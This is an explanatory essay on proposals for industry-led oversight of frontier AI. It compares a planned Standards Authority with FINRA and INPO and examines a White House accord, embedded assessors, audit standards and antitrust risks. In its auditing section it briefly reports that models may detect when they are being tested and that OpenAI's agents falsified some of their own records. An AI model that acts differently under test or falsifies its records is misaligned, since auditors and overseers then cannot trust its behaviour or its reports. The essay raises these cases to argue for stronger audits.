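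The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three leaders wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, their companies were already in private talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

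The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the new body. That plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

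The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has set out what it could do to a company that broke its rules, and it isn't clear who would join. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. Most of these details come from unnamed people familiar with the talks and could change before any launch.

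### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, but federal law generally requires firms that trade shares for the public to join it, as well as to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Unlike a chemical company in Responsible Care, a broker therefore can't escape the rules by resigning.

People from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. FINRA drafts its own rules and sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also change an existing FINRA rule without a request from FINRA.

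FINRA's examiners visit member firms and can demand their records. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and can bar individual brokers from the industry. Expulsion is worse than a fine because the firm can no longer deal with the public. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time.

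Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious fraud. In 2009 a special committee of its own board examined its handling of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA, then called NASD, received credible warnings from at least five sources but didn't properly investigate them. The SEC did no better, as its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997 but it didn't sue until 2009.

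Milder misconduct is common. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers in records from 2005 to 2015 had a history of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them, and people with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. That is a poor result for FINRA, which can ban people for life. But researchers could discover it only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, whereas INPO publishes no equivalent for nuclear plants.

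### How nuclear operators police one another

Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each American nuclear site. The team watches operators at work and in a simulator, looks at the equipment and maintenance records, and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO can't fine anyone, but its head presents the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant scored a 4 has to sit with others whose own plants could be shut down if that plant has an accident.

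The industry's insurer requires INPO membership for cover and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight. It keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needs the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner had done little in response, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In March 1987 the NRC shut Peach Bottom down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote the board a scathing letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. INPO couldn't force the company to fix the plant, and its criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

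INPO's inspectors can also miss serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found it in 2002. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure.

Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. A public-interest group sued the NRC for its copies of INPO reports and lost in 1992. The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering such information if the government released it. People living near a plant therefore still can't find out its grade, although the plant's rivals know it.

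### What the AI plan would and wouldn't have

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to join? | Yes, by law | In practice, because their insurer requires it | Undecided |
| Who can reject its rules? | The SEC | Nobody outside, but the NRC makes its own binding rules | Nobody in government |
| Who inspects members? | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Outside auditors, under its certification standards |
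| What happens to violators? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, and the NRC if they don't improve | Not set out |
| What does the public see? | Disciplinary cases, with names | Very little | Not set out |

The companies have copied FINRA's private structure, but so far they haven't secured the legal powers that make brokers comply with FINRA's rules. Their plan is closer to INPO's model, but without an insurer or a regulator to back it.

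Fines alone would have to be very large to deter violations. Suppose a company could gain $500 million by releasing a model two months early without the required tests, and auditors had a 50% chance of noticing. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion, about 14 times what Robinhood paid, for the company to expect a loss. A voluntary body would struggle to collect such a fine because the company could resign instead of paying.

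Expulsion wouldn't work much better. Brokers fear it because the law bars non-members from the market, but an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and release the same model the next day. Large customers and insurers could change this by dealing only with members, much as airline alliances require IATA's audit. The federal government showed it has some power over models when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But no federal agency licenses frontier developers or keeps inspectors at their offices, so the Standards Authority would have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to.

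### The promises made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of major AI companies and published an agreement with six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. It has two names. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company made four commitments:

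1. It will adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. It will give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems.
3. It will have independent auditors assess its models and controls.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board review reports on how the controls are working.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg, who had opposed the Standards Authority, described the accord as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

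The government then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

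| Deadline | What each company said it would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

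Deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. But their order is awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will presumably use. The board committee could meet on the day those standards are due, when there would be hardly any compliance to review.

The companies also had only four weeks to choose an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its audit were narrow and its results did not arrive until 2028.

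The accord also does not settle who counts as a competent auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would probably gain from stricter requirements. In Responsible Care, an accreditation body has to approve auditors. For AI, the Standards Authority might set the qualifications, in which case the companies under audit would have helped to decide who may audit them.

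The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but the accord and the forum's information-sharing agreement have different signatories. Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, while Amazon and Microsoft signed only the agreement. The forum lists helping to develop standards among its main jobs, so it can usefully pass on technical advice, but a company that misses a deadline should have to explain itself directly to the government.

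The one way the accord might have legal force is through the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers and has often sued those that broke promises in their own privacy policies. A firm that publicly promised an independent audit and then didn't get one might face a similar case. But the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, which would make a broken promise hard to prove. Duball also notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

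### Assessors who already work inside the labs

Two of the six companies had brought in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, before the December deadlines. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
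|---|---|---|
| Who the assessors are | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Whether they can publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Whether it can delay a report | Not among the announced powers | It can ask for a delay |

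Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish, so these terms describe its most open arrangement. OpenAI has more assessors, who may notice different things, but each has an agreed scope, and a problem could fall outside all of their scopes. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had already shown how much a company's limits on scope can leave out.

The right to publish is the most valuable term in either agreement, because a company that can veto reports can let outsiders read only the favorable ones. Redaction can greatly weaken that right, as it did when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence about the company's pace of research. A rule limiting redactions to trade secrets and dangerous details wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a company can honestly believe that its most informative figures are trade secrets. Letting a government official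 read the full version would help more, because the official could check, without publishing anything, whether the public version was misleading.

Assessors who want to come back next year also have a reason to agree to a request for a delay. A report that appears two months after a launch is much less useful to a customer than one that appears the week before.

Assessors' financial ties matter as well. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, but no money, for its Hugging Face investigation. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is a commercial company in which Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in 2025. Outsiders should know about that investment before relying on Goodfire's findings, though it doesn't make them wrong. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests paying assessors from a central fund and having someone other than the company choose them.

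Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas both AI agreements are voluntary. Even bank examiners can grow too close to the people they watch. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate why its supervisors had failed to prevent problems before the financial crisis. Beim's team found that the supervisors were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up inside their own organisation. Rotating the assessors would reduce this risk, though new people would need months to learn how a company works.

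### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, sets a more demanding standard than either the accord or the embedded assessors' agreements. Under its definition of an audit, the auditor verifies what a developer says about its own safety and security, and also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

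Suppose a company claims that it tests every new model for hacking skills before release. An auditor can verify that the company ran the tests without learning whether they were any good. Judging their quality requires a standard, which might set the minimum number of attempts, the minimum expert help the model gets, and what happens if it succeeds. If the company wrote the standard itself, the audit may show only that it met a weak one. An audit of Anthropic's compliance framework for California might have this limitation.

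The proposal also introduces four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers audits of a system within a limited period, and the highest requires continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. An insurer could tell from the level how much work lay behind a favourable report. The accord has no such levels, so a one-week visit and a year of continuous monitoring could both count as an external audit.

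When the proposal appeared, even the best outside assessments lacked features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of a company's private records. Embedding has since narrowed that gap by letting METR's staff examine internal data that no outsider would have seen a year earlier. But embedded assessors choose questions to investigate, and they don't certify that a company has met a common standard, which nobody has written yet.

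Auditors also face a greater risk of being deceived by the product itself in AI than in other industries. Unlike an aircraft, a model may detect that it is being tested, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records. At the highest level of assurance, auditors would therefore need to secure their own copies of the logs while the model is running, instead of asking the company for them afterwards.

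Companies have been more cautious about how far outside checking should go. In its technical report on third-party assessments, Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that these can build confidence in a developer's claims and add independent methods and expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". That leaves the decision with the developer, who might decide against an outside assessment when it expects bad results.

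Security is the best argument for this caution. Giving an auditor access to a model's code and internal files gives thieves one more person to steal them from. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that access to technical information makes an audit better but increases the risk of a leak, while using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the audit less independent. It adds that more frequent audits stay up to date but slow people's work. An internal audit team could do routine checks and give outside auditors a record to test, much as Boeing's own engineers handle calculations that the FAA can review. The internal team can't replace outside auditors, because the company still sets the team's pay.

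### For and against letting industry lead

Supporters of industry-led rules argue first that there is little alternative for now. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". A private body could start work within months and revise its tests as models change.

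Another argument for industry-run standards is expertise. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone from outside to get into them. This is partly true, but a public body can hire people who understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute has spent three years testing frontier models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has overtaken several of the practices that companies use to manage risk. The institute offers to help write better ones but doesn't want to impose requirements. A government with the expertise to test models can also judge a standard that companies have drafted.

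Critics doubt the companies' motives more than their knowledge. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Critics gained another example on the day the companies signed the accord, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball recounts. An external auditor might have found and disclosed those warnings, but only if the audit covered staff complaints and the auditor could publish their contents.

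The companies asked for federal oversight first, which counts in their favour, because a company that only wanted to deflect criticism probably wouldn't have started by inviting a regulator. But the result matters more to outsiders than the intention, and without the SEC's role the same plan protects the public much less. Technical expertise doesn't guarantee good standards, since the oil industry's standards before Deepwater Horizon also came from people who knew the technology well.

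The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA, which a government agency oversees, and most of the critics' complaints are about the lack of such an agency. It is harder to decide whether the Standards Authority should open before it has a regulator. Opening early would let companies test auditing methods now, and Congress could later give legal force to whatever works, as it did with the drug standards in the pharmacopeia. But politicians may treat a weak private body as proof that they needn't act. The founders could reduce that risk by committing in the body's charter to accept a federal overseer as soon as one exists.

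### When rivals write the rules together

Antitrust law limits what three competitors can agree on. They can usually share methods for testing a model, but an agreement to delay a product or cap its capabilities looks more like restricting competition, whatever their reason.

Courts have also dealt with companies that use safety standards against rivals. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings, proposed that the National Fire Protection Association approve its product. Steel manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* that the steel manufacturer leading the campaign was not immune from antitrust liability, even though many local governments routinely adopted the association's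 code as law.

Some AI developers fear something similar. Cohere is a Canadian company that makes smaller models and releases many of them openly. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has an interest in weaker rules, but the three founders, whose best models are all closed, also have an interest in rules that suit closed models.

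A standard could shut out developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. For example, it might require every developer to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI could comply because its customers reach its best models through its own computers, but a developer that has already released a model's weights can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

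The rule might still be right. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, being unable to recall it is a danger in itself. So the founders should have to say what harm a rule prevents and allow any method that prevents it equally well. A model with no dangerous abilities might then need no monitoring.

Cost can also exclude rivals. If every member had to spend $20 million a year on audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for one with $200 million. Fees that rise with revenue, or rules that apply only above a certain capability level, would solve most of this problem.

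Government oversight would also help protect the companies from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could use antitrust law to challenge the fixed commissions charged by members of the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those commissions. A body without government oversight doesn't have this exemption. A 2004 law reduces the antitrust damages that standards organisations may have to pay if they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. The law still gives the Standards Authority a practical reason to admit open-model developers, independent researchers and the public to its committees.

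### Supplying the missing backstop

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that the accord leaves room for future federal legislation. The law on brokers shows that this legislation would need to require developers above some level of capability to join the standards body, so that a company couldn't avoid an audit by leaving. It would also need to give a federal agency the power to reject the body's rules, to write its own where the body had failed to, and to see unredacted audit reports. Companies would need a right of appeal, since their competitors could otherwise use the body to punish them.

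The Constitution may require a right of appeal. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't use government power without government supervision. Congress therefore couldn't make membership of the Standards Authority compulsory and leave the companies to run it. Some agency would need enough expert staff to review the Authority's decisions, and those staff would cost money even if industry paid for the testing.

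Until Congress acts, state law could provide a small part of the backstop. If a company wrote the Standards Authority's rules into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, the state could penalise it for breaking them. But the maximum fine is too small to deter a company from a profitable launch. The company could also remove the rules, although it would have to explain the change publicly.
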